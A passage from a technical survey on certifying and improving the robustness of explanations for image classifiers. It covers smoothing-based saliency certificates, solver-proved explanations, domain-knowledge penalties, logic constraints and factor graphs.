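The two-feature example reaches this worst case. Let the score of $a$ be 1 where $a$ is the more important feature and 0 elsewhere. Its average at (1.01, 1.00) is 0.528, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.528) = 0.071$. The step to (1.00, 1.01) has length 0.014, so the bound lets this value fall by 0.141, to −0.071. That corresponds to an average of 0.472, which is the actual average at the new point.

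To guarantee that feature $i$ stays ahead of feature $j$, one has to allow for $i$ falling while $j$ rises. With an L2 budget of $\rho$, the condition is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar h_j(x)) \ge \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}$$

In the example, this certifies that $a$ stays first up to $\rho = 0.0071$, the distance from the point to the fold. Smoothing made the scores much steadier, but here it did not extend the range over which $a$ ranks first.

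Levine and colleagues use the condition to certify a minimum top-$k$ overlap. Suppose that $k = 1{,}000$ and that the 800th-largest score satisfies the condition against the 1,200th-largest. If fewer than 800 of the original top 1,000 features stayed in the top 1,000 after a perturbation, at least 201 new features would have entered it. Only 199 features originally ranked between 1,001 and 1,199, so at least one new feature would have come from rank 1,200 or below and overtaken a member of the original top 800. The condition rules this out, so the overlap is at least 80%.

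Since nobody can compute the exact averages, the proof has to allow for sampling error. For $n$ features, $q$ noisy copies and a confidence of $p$, the error in each average is at most

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

At 95% confidence, 50 copies of an image with 150,528 values give $c = 0.395$. Two features would need averages at least 0.79 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the certificate useless. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies instead, which reduces $c$ to 0.031.

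Even then, SmoothGrad with its scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 gave vacuous guarantees on ImageNet, probably because a few very large gradient values squeeze all the others towards zero. Setting the top 1% of values to one and the low scores to zero was enough to give useful guarantees, which supports this explanation. Sparsified SmoothGrad goes further and sets the top fraction of the scores in each noisy copy to one and the rest to zero before averaging. In the two-feature example, rescaling (3, 1) to (1, 1/3) certifies the order up to 0.0052, and sparsifying it to (1, 0) certifies it up to 0.0071. The drawback is that the final score measures how often a feature ranks near the top rather than how important it is.

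The ImageNet certificates used an L2 budget of 0.03 on a 0–1 scale, which is enough to change a single colour value by about 8 levels out of 255. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels needs about 400 times that budget.

A map can be stable even if its certificate is weak. When Levine and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network, a slightly relaxed version of the sparsified method resisted the attack much better than SmoothGrad. A variant that averages squared gradients did at least as well as the relaxed version, even though its certificates were also vacuous. They describe their own certificate as loose for perturbations of the size used in that attack.

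The guarantee compares the sampled map of the original input with the exact average at the perturbed input, but a recipient would get a second sampled map, which has its own error. The guarantee also holds whether or not the predicted class changes, so it can guarantee similar maps even where the explanation should change.

The same inequality applies to concept scores, since they also lie between 0 and 1. If "black wing" has an average score of 0.9 over the noisy copies, the average stays above 0.5 for every perturbation with an L2 length up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28\,\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.15$, that limit is 0.19, not accounting for sampling error.

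### Certificates for single pixels

One overlap figure for a whole image doesn't tell a radiologist which bright spots are safe to rely on. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, for any attribution method. They draw noisy copies of the image, compute a map for each and mark the top K% of pixels. A pixel gets the label "important" if it is in the top K% with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and "unimportant" if it is outside with a probability above $\tau$. Otherwise the method abstains. A label holds for every perturbation shorter than

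$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

Their main settings were $\sigma = 0.15$, $\tau = 0.75$ and 100 noisy copies, with an error probability of 0.001, which gives a radius of 0.10. For a single pixel tested alone, at least 89 of the 100 copies would have to agree to show, at that error probability, that the true probability of agreement exceeds 75%. A radius of 0.10 is enough to change one pixel by about 25 levels or 100 pixels by about 2.5 levels each, based on scaling down the figures in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

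Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. At the input layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no certifiable pixels. LRP had many more, and RISE, which averages the model's output over many random masks, had the most. They also placed four photographs of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the certified important pixels fell in the correct photograph. When they certified only the top 10% of pixels, LRP, RISE and a method that slides a grey patch over the image scored close to perfect.

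At the last convolutional layer, the plain gradient had one of the highest shares of certified pixels but located the right photograph no better than chance. It produced a nearly constant grid pattern for every image, much like the uniform grey map. Deleting its certified pixels still sharply reduced the network's confidence, so the map would have passed if deletion had been the only test. Anani and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that blanking a grid of pixels damages any picture.

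The share of certified pixels includes those certified as unimportant. With K at 5%, 90% or more of a map's pixels could be certified without any being certified as important. A developer should therefore report the share for each label separately.

### Certifying the prediction when the explanation grows

Some certificates concern whether an explanation is sufficient, without perturbing the input. The explanation is a set of features, such as the quarter of the image patches with the highest SHAP scores, and the model receives only those patches, with the rest blanked out. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) show a vision transformer that classifies the selected patches as a goldfish, but as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, when it receives one more patch from the same photograph.

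They call an explanation incrementally stable with radius $r$ if adding any $r$ or fewer features leaves the class unchanged. To guarantee this, they replace the model $h$ with an average over random masks $s$ that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[h(x \odot s)\big]$$

Adding a feature to the explanation can affect $h$ only when the mask keeps that feature, which happens with probability $\lambda$. Since $h$ is a probability, it then changes by at most 1, so each added feature changes $f$ by at most $\lambda$. The leading class can lose $\lambda$ while the runner-up gains $\lambda$, which gives the radius

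$$r = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2\lambda}$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two highest class probabilities on the explanation alone. If these are 0.80 and 0.10, then $\lambda = 1/8$ gives 2.8, so any two patches can be added safely. With $\lambda = 1/2$ the result is 0.7, which guarantees nothing. The radius can never exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, or four patches at $\lambda = 1/8$. Gaussian noise would not work here, because adding noise to a mask turns some of its zeros into small non-zero values and lets hidden patches leak through.

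If each patch were masked independently, computing the exact average over $n$ patches would take $2^n$ evaluations. Xue and colleagues avoid this by giving each patch a fixed number between 0 and 1 and adding the same random shift to all of them, wrapping around at 1. The mask keeps a patch if the result is at most $\lambda$. With 64 possible shifts, 64 evaluations give the exact average, so the certificate has no sampling error.

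Accuracy drops considerably at small $\lambda$, where the base model receives only an eighth of the image, and the drop was largest for ResNet-50. The guarantee also appears very conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for harmful additions, the explanations often withstood changes to up to half of the input, far beyond the certified radius.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give up the worst case in return for larger radii and an unmodified model. They estimate the stability rate, the share of additions of up to $r$ features that preserve the class, by trying random additions. Estimating it to within $\varepsilon'$ with a failure probability of at most $\delta'$ takes

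$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\varepsilon'^2}$$

samples. With both set to 0.1, this is 150 model evaluations per input, regardless of the size of the model or the image. On image classifiers, LIME and SHAP explanations had higher rates than gradient-based ones, while on a language model the methods were hard to tell apart. Mild smoothing with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, too weak for a useful worst-case certificate, often raised the rate at little cost in accuracy.

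Jin and colleagues also offer a "hard" certificate. If 22 sampled additions all preserve the class, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of all additions would change it. The name is misleading, because the certificate still allows many harmful additions. In their image experiments the explanation has 49 of 196 patches, so there are about 530,000 ways to add up to three of the other 147. Up to 53,000 of these could change the class, and an attacker needs only one. A single patch that always changes the class when added would appear in only 2% of the additions, and 22 random samples would miss it 64% of the time. The rate is a good way to compare explanation methods, but it does not protect against an attacker who chooses the patches.

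### Bounding the gradient with intervals

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, certify the gradient map itself without sampling. They replace each input value with an interval, such as 0.50 ± 0.025, and compute the range of values each unit can take, which limits the unit's slope. Multiplying the slope ranges backwards through the layers gives a lower and an upper bound for every entry of the gradient, using about as much computation as four forward passes.

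In the two-feature example, written as $a + 3b + \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 2b)$, the unit's input at (1.01, 1.00) is 0.02. If each feature can change by 0.001, that input stays between 0.016 and 0.024, so the unit is always on and the gradient is certain to remain (3, 1). If each feature can change by 0.01, the input ranges from −0.02 to 0.06, so the unit may be on or off and its slope may be anything from 0 to 1. Each entry of the gradient is then bounded between 1 and 3. These bounds are correct, but they also allow (1, 1) and (3, 3), which never occur, because the calculation bounds each entry separately although both depend on the same unit. This looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

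As a result, the method gave useful certificates only for networks trained to have narrow intervals. To train such networks, Wicker and colleagues added the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss. They tested this on two financial datasets, handwritten digits and small medical images of 784 to 2,352 values. The digit networks had either two fully connected layers of 128 units or four layers, including convolutions. On the medical images, the certificates covered changes of up to 0.025 in each value, or about 6 levels. An ordinary network for detecting pneumonia withstood the attacks they tried, but they could not certify it.

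The training reduced accuracy by about 5% on skin images, 3% on chest x-rays, and, on digits, about 2% for each 0.01 added to the training budget. This drop makes sense because the penalty is zero only if the gradient is constant throughout the budget. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the strongest penalty produced a linear classifier. The certificates for images also do not prove full stability. Most rule out only 20 target maps, each with a bright square near a corner, so the explanation may still change to a different map.

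### Explanations proved by a solver

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. Allowing any values at all tends to produce very large sets. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, therefore let the other features vary only within a budget. If $A$ is the explanation and $B$ contains all the other features, the requirement is

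$$x'_A = x_A, \;\; \|x'_B - x_B\| \le \varepsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

The algorithm goes through the features one at a time. At each step, it uses a solver, a program that can prove statements about a neural network, to check whether the class is certain to stay the same if the current feature varies along with all those already in $B$. If so, the feature goes into $B$. If not, it goes into $A$, the explanation, and the solver returns an input with a different class, which serves as a counterfactual for that feature.

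Suppose a model approves an application when $S = \max(3a + b,\; a + 3b)$ is at least 3.5, and each feature can vary by 0.2. At $(a, b) = (1.01, 1.00)$, the score is 4.03.

1. Let $b$ vary. The lowest score is at $b = 0.80$, where $S = 3.83$. The application still succeeds, so $b$ is free.
2. Let $a$ vary as well. At (0.81, 0.80) the score is 3.23 and the application fails, so $a$ must stay fixed.

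The proved explanation is $\{a\}$. Starting with $a$ would have given $\{b\}$, which is equally valid. Wu and colleagues test how much the output changes when each feature is deleted or reversed, then free the least sensitive features first. With deletion, this rule gives $\{a\}$ at (1.01, 1.00) and $\{b\}$ at (1.00, 1.01). The proof guarantees that the prediction is stable while the explanation's features stay fixed, but not that a neighbouring input gets the same explanation.

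On handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 5%, the explanations averaged 181 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds each. On traffic signs, with a limit of 0.5%, they averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. A faster solver that sometimes returns "unknown" cut the time for digits to 106 seconds, but the explanations grew to 331 pixels because they must include every pixel the solver can't rule out. LIME took about 9 seconds per digit but provides no guarantees.

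Wu and colleagues also report that only 37 of 100 digit explanations from Anchors, a method that looks for nearly sufficient image segments, survived 1,000 perturbations, compared with a guaranteed 100% for VeriX, their own method. The comparison is unfair to Anchors because the test of Anchors replaced the background with parts of other images, a far larger change than the 5% within which the VeriX guarantee holds.

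The budget largely determines the size of the explanation. For one image of a zero, the explanation shrank as the budget fell, and at 1% it was empty because no change of that size could alter the prediction. That is a strong result, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the prediction depends on.

Solvers can now handle larger networks than those in earlier work, which had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and separated two digits. The VeriX tests used fully connected and convolutional networks, including one that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from images of 27 by 54 pixels. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces VeriX+, a successor that produces smaller explanations in less time. Large photographs are still much harder, because the algorithm makes one query per pixel and each query is NP-complete for a ReLU network. At the speed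 of the digit experiment, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take about three hours, and queries about a network large enough to classify it would be far slower.

### What each certificate covers

The word "certified" can refer to very different guarantees.

| Source | What stays the same | Changes covered | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | A minimum share of the top features | L2 length up to 0.03 | 8,192 gradients |
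| Anani and colleagues | Each certified pixel's label | L2 length up to 0.10 | 100 maps |
| Xue and colleagues | The class | Adding at most $1/(2\lambda)$ features | 64 model evaluations |
| Jin and colleagues | The class, for an estimated share of additions | Adding up to $r$ features | 150 model evaluations |
| Wicker and colleagues | The range of each gradient entry | 0.025 per value | About 4 forward passes |
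| Wu and colleagues | The class, with the explanation's features fixed | 5% per pixel (digits) | 175 seconds |

Three of the six describe how the map behaves when the input changes. The other three describe the prediction, so a developer can't cite them as proof that the map is stable.

A certificate holds only for its own norm and radius. Within those limits, it covers unknown perturbations as well as known ones, which adversarial training cannot guarantee. But even a slight shift of a photograph can have an L2 length hundreds of times the largest smoothing radius in the table. Adding enough noise to cover much larger changes would leave no photograph visible. To cover a change of 8 levels in every value of a 224-by-224-pixel image, the formula of Anani and colleagues with $\tau = 0.75$ would need noise with a standard deviation of 18 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

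### When stability costs faithfulness

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that interpretations with a robustness guarantee should help to uncover faithful ones, though it concedes that this depends on how faithfulness is measured. The last-layer gradients in the experiments of Anani and colleagues are a counterexample, since they were highly certifiable but pointed to the right photograph only by chance. Similarly, in a related setting, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that one of its training methods made predictions more robust to changes in misleading shortcuts but lowered a measure of how well the explanation matched the model.

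Smoothing creates this conflict because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score, $\mathbb{E}[S(x + \eta)]$. A SmoothGrad map therefore explains a blurred model faithfully, but it becomes unfaithful when a developer uses it to explain the original model's predictions. At (1.50, 1.00) with $\sigma = 1$, the weight of $a$ is 2.28 in the blurred model and 3 in the original.

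The developer can remove the mismatch by also using the blurred model for predictions, if it is accurate enough. Xue and colleagues do this with their masked model, so their guarantees apply to the same model that makes the predictions. For SmoothGrad, this works only with signed gradients, because taking absolute values or sparsifying each copy's gradients before averaging, as the certificates of Levine and colleagues require, produces a map that is no longer the gradient of any averaged score.

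## Putting domain knowledge into a model through training penalties and built-in rules

A certificate can guarantee that a saliency map stays the same, but not that it makes sense. If a classifier recognises pneumonia by the watermark of a hospital that treats severe cases, smoothing may only produce a steadier bright spot on the watermark. A radiologist knows that a watermark isn't evidence of disease, and a developer can build such knowledge into a model without predicting how someone might perturb the x-ray.

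### Telling the model what to ignore

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask an expert to mark the irrelevant features of training examples in a mask $A$. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

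where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The first term rewards right answers, the second penalises gradients on the marked features, and the third is ordinary weight decay. Ross and colleagues don't reward large gradients on relevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Suppose a model computes the log-odds of pneumonia as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 - 2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the lung has an opacity and $x_2$ is 1 if the x-ray has the watermark. In the training data, every sick patient has both and every healthy patient has neither, so the data determine only the sum $w_1 + w_2$.

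| Weights (opacity, watermark) | Sick, with watermark | Healthy, with watermark | Penalty per x-ray, before $\lambda_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 88% | 88% | 9.3 |
| (2, 2) | 88% | 50% | 2.3 |
| (4, 0) | 88% | 12% | 0 |

The middle columns show the predicted probability of pneumonia. All three models fit the training data equally well, and weight decay alone would favour (2, 2). Marking the watermark as irrelevant makes training favour (4, 0), the only one of the three that gives the healthy patient a low probability.

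Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on normal digits.

The developer can't choose $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy if the validation images contain the same watermark, because the model that relies on it will score best. Ross and colleagues instead raise $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms have similar sizes. An expert also has to spend time making the masks, although a few may be enough. On small artificial images, about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, changed which rule the network learned, and 50 were enough when every training batch included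 annotated examples. If nobody knows what to mark, the developer can train a series of models, penalising each for large gradients where the earlier ones had them, and ask an expert which model relies on the most sensible features.

The penalty can miss a feature the model relies on if that feature's effect has levelled off, because the gradient there is small, as in the earlier score $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. With two classes, the derivative in the formula is $(1-2p)$ times the derivative of the log-odds, where $p$ is the probability of one class. The derivative in the formula is therefore zero at the decision boundary, where $p = 1/2$, however much the model relies on the watermark there.

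Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise a different kind of attribution, contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's output into a part due to a chosen group of features and a remainder, and carries both forward to the class scores. The penalty is the distance between the group's part, $\beta$, and a target that the developer sets, such as zero for the watermark. The penalty can cover combinations of pixels as well as single pixels. It needs no second derivatives, so it takes less memory than a gradient penalty when the developer retrains only the last layers of a network.

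They applied this to about 21,700 photographs of skin lesions. Roughly half of the benign photographs contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did, so an ordinary network learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign. They measured performance on test photographs without patches using the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that were correct.

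| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the photographs that have patches | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.61 |

Leaving out the affected photographs gave more than half of the improvement without any penalty. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because its memory use required small batches and a low learning rate. In a harder experiment, colour revealed the digit in the training data but was misleading in the test data. The decomposition penalty raised accuracy there from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is still far from solving the problem.

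Rieger and colleagues marked the patches automatically, using a program that divided each photograph into segments and selected those whose colour differed substantially from a typical Caucasian skin tone. On a patient with darker skin, this program could mark healthy skin, or the lesion itself, as irrelevant. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model. A rule applied automatically to thousands of images can repeat one mistake in all of them.

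How well these penalties protect the map depends on where a perturbation falls, not on its kind. If the model ignores the watermark, blurring, recolouring or removing it changes neither the prediction nor the map. But the penalty does not steady the map when someone perturbs the lung. A mask that marks every feature would steady it, but the method would then use no domain knowledge and become the general gradient penalty that developers use to reduce curvature.

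### What the theory promises

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, ask when such knowledge helps a model to learn. They write a constraint as $g(h, x) \in C(x)$, where $g(h,x)$ is the explanation of model $h$ at input $x$ and $C(x)$ is the set of acceptable explanations. Let $\mathcal H_\tau$ be the class of models whose average violation is at most $\tau$. Leaving aside the error from checking the constraint on a finite sample, the model in this class with the fewest training errors satisfies

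$$\mathrm{err}(h) \le \mathrm{err}(h^*_\tau) + 2R_n(\mathcal H_\tau) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $h^*_\tau$ is the best model in the class, $n$ is the number of labelled examples, and $R_n$ measures how easily the class can fit random labels. A constraint makes the class smaller and so reduces $R_n$, which means that fewer labels are needed for the same guarantee. If the constraint is wrong, however, it may exclude every good model and increase the first term.

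For a linear model with 1,000 features and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the formula reduces the bound on $R_n$ to about a tenth of its original value if an expert knows the direction of the weight vector to within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). Since the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the model would then need only a hundredth of the labels to reach the original bound. The saving would be far smaller if the expert knew only that the watermark is irrelevant, because that fixes just one of the 1,000 weights.

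The theory also covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. Even for those inputs, if a model satisfies the constraint on 150 annotated examples, the sampling term alone allows an average violation of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, at 95% confidence. The bound gives no protection against an attacker, because an attacker chooses atypical inputs.

The gradients of the explanation penalty took 2.5 times as long to compute as those of the ordinary loss. Pukdee and colleagues reduce the computing time by alternating between two models, a teacher and a student. They adjust the teacher to satisfy the constraint while keeping its predictions on unlabelled data close to the current student's, then train the student on the labels and the teacher's predictions. For text from YouTube and Yelp, the constraints came from simple keyword rules, such as one that treats "delicious" as a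 sign of a positive review. Although the rules were imperfect, the method was more accurate than the alternatives for most of the label counts tested.

### Labels that obey a hierarchy

A penalty only discourages violations, whereas a layer built into the network can make some of them impossible. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, consider labels that form a hierarchy, such as "stomach" within "gastrointestinal system". Their network, C-HMCNN, first computes a score $h_B$ for every label $B$. A final layer then replaces each label's score with the highest score among the label and everything below it:

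$$\mathrm{out}_A = \max_{B \in \mathcal D_A} h_B$$

where $\mathcal D_A$ contains $A$ and its sublabels. Suppose the network gives "stomach" 0.3 and "gastrointestinal system" 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, it would report a stomach that belongs to no gastrointestinal system. The layer raises the second score to $\max(0.1, 0.3) = 0.3$, so no threshold can produce that contradiction.

The maximum causes a problem in training. If the x-ray shows another part of the gastrointestinal system, the correct labels are "no" for stomach and "yes" for gastrointestinal system. But the output of 0.3 for gastrointestinal system comes from the stomach score. The ordinary loss has a slope of −1.9 with respect to that score, so training raises it. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore let a sublabel's score count toward a correct parent label only if the sublabel is also correct. The slope is then +1.4 for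 the stomach score and −10 for the parent's own score, so training lowers the stomach score and raises the parent's.

Of the 20 datasets tested, most of them about gene functions, C-HMCNN gave the best results on 17. Biologists had already written the hierarchies, some with more than 4,000 labels, and the layer adds no parameters to train. Getting the rules therefore takes the developer almost no work in such a field, but in a field without an agreed classification the developer would have to write them.

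The guarantee holds for every input and every kind of perturbation because it covers only how the outputs relate to one another, not whether they are correct. If an attacker lowers the score for "gastrointestinal system" but leaves "stomach" at 0.9, the layer restores the parent to 0.9. If the attacker instead raises "stomach" to 0.9 on an image of a lung, the layer raises the parent too, which makes the false explanation more coherent. If the layer instead lowered the sublabel to the minimum of the two scores, an attacker who suppressed the parent would also suppress a correct "stomach".

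A hierarchy also can't express that two labels exclude each other, so C-HMCNN may still predict both a stomach and a respiratory system in an image that shows only one organ. *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extends the layer to a richer language of logical rules. Developers of concept models have begun to use language models to write the structure. Sinha and Zhang describe SupCBM, a 2024 design that arranges concepts in a two-level tree with the help of a language model. Of the ten designs they compare, only SupCBM has such a structure, and they don't credit it with robustness to perturbations.

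### Explanations that are themselves rules

A model can also learn rules from data and present them as its explanations. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021) introduces a family of networks that predict classes from concepts and describe each class with a logical formula. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) uses one of these networks to explain another model, and describes the formula as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of concepts joined by "and". A formula for crows might be "(black wing and black beak) or (black wing and grey neck)". *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021) aims to keep such formulas short.

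*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a new rule for each input. The model represents each concept with a truth value between 0 and 1 and an embedding, a vector that holds more information. One small network uses the embedding to determine whether the concept matters for the class, and another uses it to determine whether the concept should be present or absent. The model then applies the resulting rule to the truth values alone.

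Suppose a piece of fruit has truth values of 0.8 for "soft", 0.2 for "round" and 0.9 for "yellow", and the networks produce the rule "banana if not round and yellow". "Not round" has a truth value of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and "and" takes the minimum, so the score for "banana" is $\min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8$. Changing the truth value of "soft" doesn't affect the score as long as the rule stays the same. The rule is faithful to this last step because the model uses it to compute the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the networks selected these concepts.

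The model learns its rules from data, but people usually have to label the concepts those rules use. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, it learned the concepts from the sums alone. It reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for systems that were given the rules of addition. One of its learned rules was that 3 and 6 make 8, although this rule applied to only one of 10,000 training examples. Learned rules reflect the data, so if every crow in the data sits on a telephone wire, the model can learn "crow if black wing and wire", which fits the data but is wrong about crows in general.

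Barbiero and colleagues also tested whether the rules were stable. They added Gaussian noise of increasing size, kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same, and measured the relative change in each concept's importance. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. ReLU Net belongs to the Logic Explained Networks family.

| Dataset | Concepts in an average rule | Deep Concept Reasoner | ReLU Net | LIME |
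|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 of 2 | 0.000 | 0.939 | 0.984 |
| Trigonometry | 3 of 3 | 0.000 | 0.110 | 0.013 |
| Vectors | 2 of 2 | 0.165 | 0.148 | 0.592 |
| Molecules | 13.6 of 30 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 1.900 |

The zeros for XOR and trigonometry mean little because every rule in those tasks contained every concept, so no concept could enter or leave. The result for molecules is stronger evidence because the rules had to select from 30 concepts. The comparison with LIME is less informative because LIME was explaining a different model, XGBoost, and LIME's random sampling adds variation.

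None of this shows that the rules would survive an attack. Random noise is seldom the worst case, and noise of this type can't be added to a molecule's list of atoms and bonds, so it probably entered after the step that extracts the concepts. An attacker who perturbs pixels does the damage during that step. If an attack lowers "yellow" from 0.9 to 0.1, the model will apply a sensible rule to a false description of the fruit. Protection at the rule stage therefore depends on how well the concept predictor withstands each kind of perturbation.

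A more recent design, *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025), explicitly models uncertainty about the rule itself. It uses the probability that each concept is required for a class to calculate the probability that an input has all the required concepts. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that whether a concept is required doesn't depend on which concepts are present. It doesn't address errors in the concepts themselves.

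### Broken rules as an alarm

When a perturbation does corrupt the labels, they may contradict one another, which a program can detect. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, turn each known relation into a penalty. "Every cat is an animal" becomes

$$f_{\text{cat}}(x)\,\big(1 - f_{\text{animal}}(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is the score for a label. The penalty is large only if the model reports a cat that is not an animal. During training, the weighted sum of these penalties joins the ordinary loss and can use unlabelled images. After training, the same sum serves as an alarm, and the system rejects any input for which it exceeds a threshold.

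The example has four labels (cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle) and four rules. With invented scores, listed in that order, and equal weights, the penalties for a photograph of a motorbike could be as follows.

| Rule | Clean photograph (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) | Attack towards "cat" (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8) | Attack that allows for the rules (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is an animal | 0 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
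| A motorbike is a vehicle | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A vehicle is not an animal | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| At least one label applies | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.19 |

A threshold of 0.5 catches the simple attack but misses one that also raises "animal" and lowers "vehicle", because the false labels are then as consistent as the true ones were. Melacci and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. The alarm detected adversarial examples effectively, especially when the attacker didn't know the rules, even though training had used no attacks. An adaptive attack that used the rules could bypass it, but needed a larger perturbation.

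The alarm takes little work to set up and run, since someone who knows the domain can write a few rules and checking them takes only simple arithmetic on the outputs. It works for any norm or kind of perturbation, but only if the perturbation breaks a rule. In a bird model, removing "black wing" from a crow breaks a rule that crows have black wings, but replacing "hooked beak" with "straight beak" sets off the alarm only if a rule links the species to its beak. A real crow with white feathers can also set off a false alarm.

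Rules about inputs can serve the same purpose in tables, where the columns constrain one another. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) learns such rules from data on phishing and network intrusion. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples from a standard gradient attack broke the rules, so checking inputs against them would have caught those examples before they reached the model. In one domain, moving the examples to values that satisfied the rules restored 34% of the model's accuracy. An attacker who follows the rules would still pass this check, but would have fewer perturbations to choose from.

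A built-in rule can hide the violations that would trigger an alarm. Once the layer of C-HMCNN has raised the score for "animal" to match "cat", the output always satisfies the cat rule, so checking that rule can no longer reveal an attack. A developer who wants both the rule and the alarm should check the scores before they enter the layer.

Rejecting an input also leaves the user without an explanation. A doctor whose scan sets off the alarm learns that the reported findings conflict, but not which of them is wrong. In the cat example, either lowering "cat" or raising "animal" would satisfy the broken rule, but only lowering "cat" would bring the labels closer to the motorbike in the photograph. The alarm gives only the current total, 0.91, which doesn't show which change to make. Correcting the explanation therefore takes a further step, in which a program checks each possible change against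 all the rules by recalculating the total. Lowering "cat" to 0 reduces the total to 0.32, whereas raising "animal" to 0.9 leaves it at 0.83, because the labels then describe a vehicle that is an animal.

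## Detecting and repairing illogical explanations with a factor graph

To correct the labels of the motorbike photograph, a program had to try each change and recalculate the total penalty. That is easy with four rules, but a bird model with 112 concepts can have thousands, and most of them don't involve the concept that changed. A factor graph records which rules involve which concepts, so the program has to recalculate only the penalties for rules that involve the changed concept. Researchers had used factor graphs to protect predictions for some years before Li and colleagues applied them to explanations.

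### Variables, factors and weights

A factor graph has two kinds of node. A variable stands for a statement that may be true or false, such as "this image shows a cat". A factor stands for a rule, such as "every cat is an animal", and edges connect it to the variables in the rule. The factor's function $\psi_i$ returns 1 if the current values satisfy the rule and 0 if they break it. Its weight $w_i$ expresses confidence in the rule. Together, the factors give each assignment of values $v$ a probability:

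$$P(v) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_i w_i \psi_i(v)\big)}{\sum_{v'} \exp\big(\sum_i w_i \psi_i(v')\big)}$$

The denominator, called the normaliser, makes the probabilities of all possible assignments add up to one. If two assignments differ only in that one breaks a rule of weight $w$, the one that breaks it is $e^w$ times less probable. A weight of 0.5 makes it 1.65 times less probable, which discourages the violation, and a weight of 10.5 makes it about 36,000 times less probable, which almost forbids it.

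### Correcting predictions

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, combined a road-sign classifier with weaker detectors for colours, shapes and contents. If an attacker makes the classifier mistake a rectangular speed-limit sign for a stop sign, a separate octagon detector may still correctly find no octagon.

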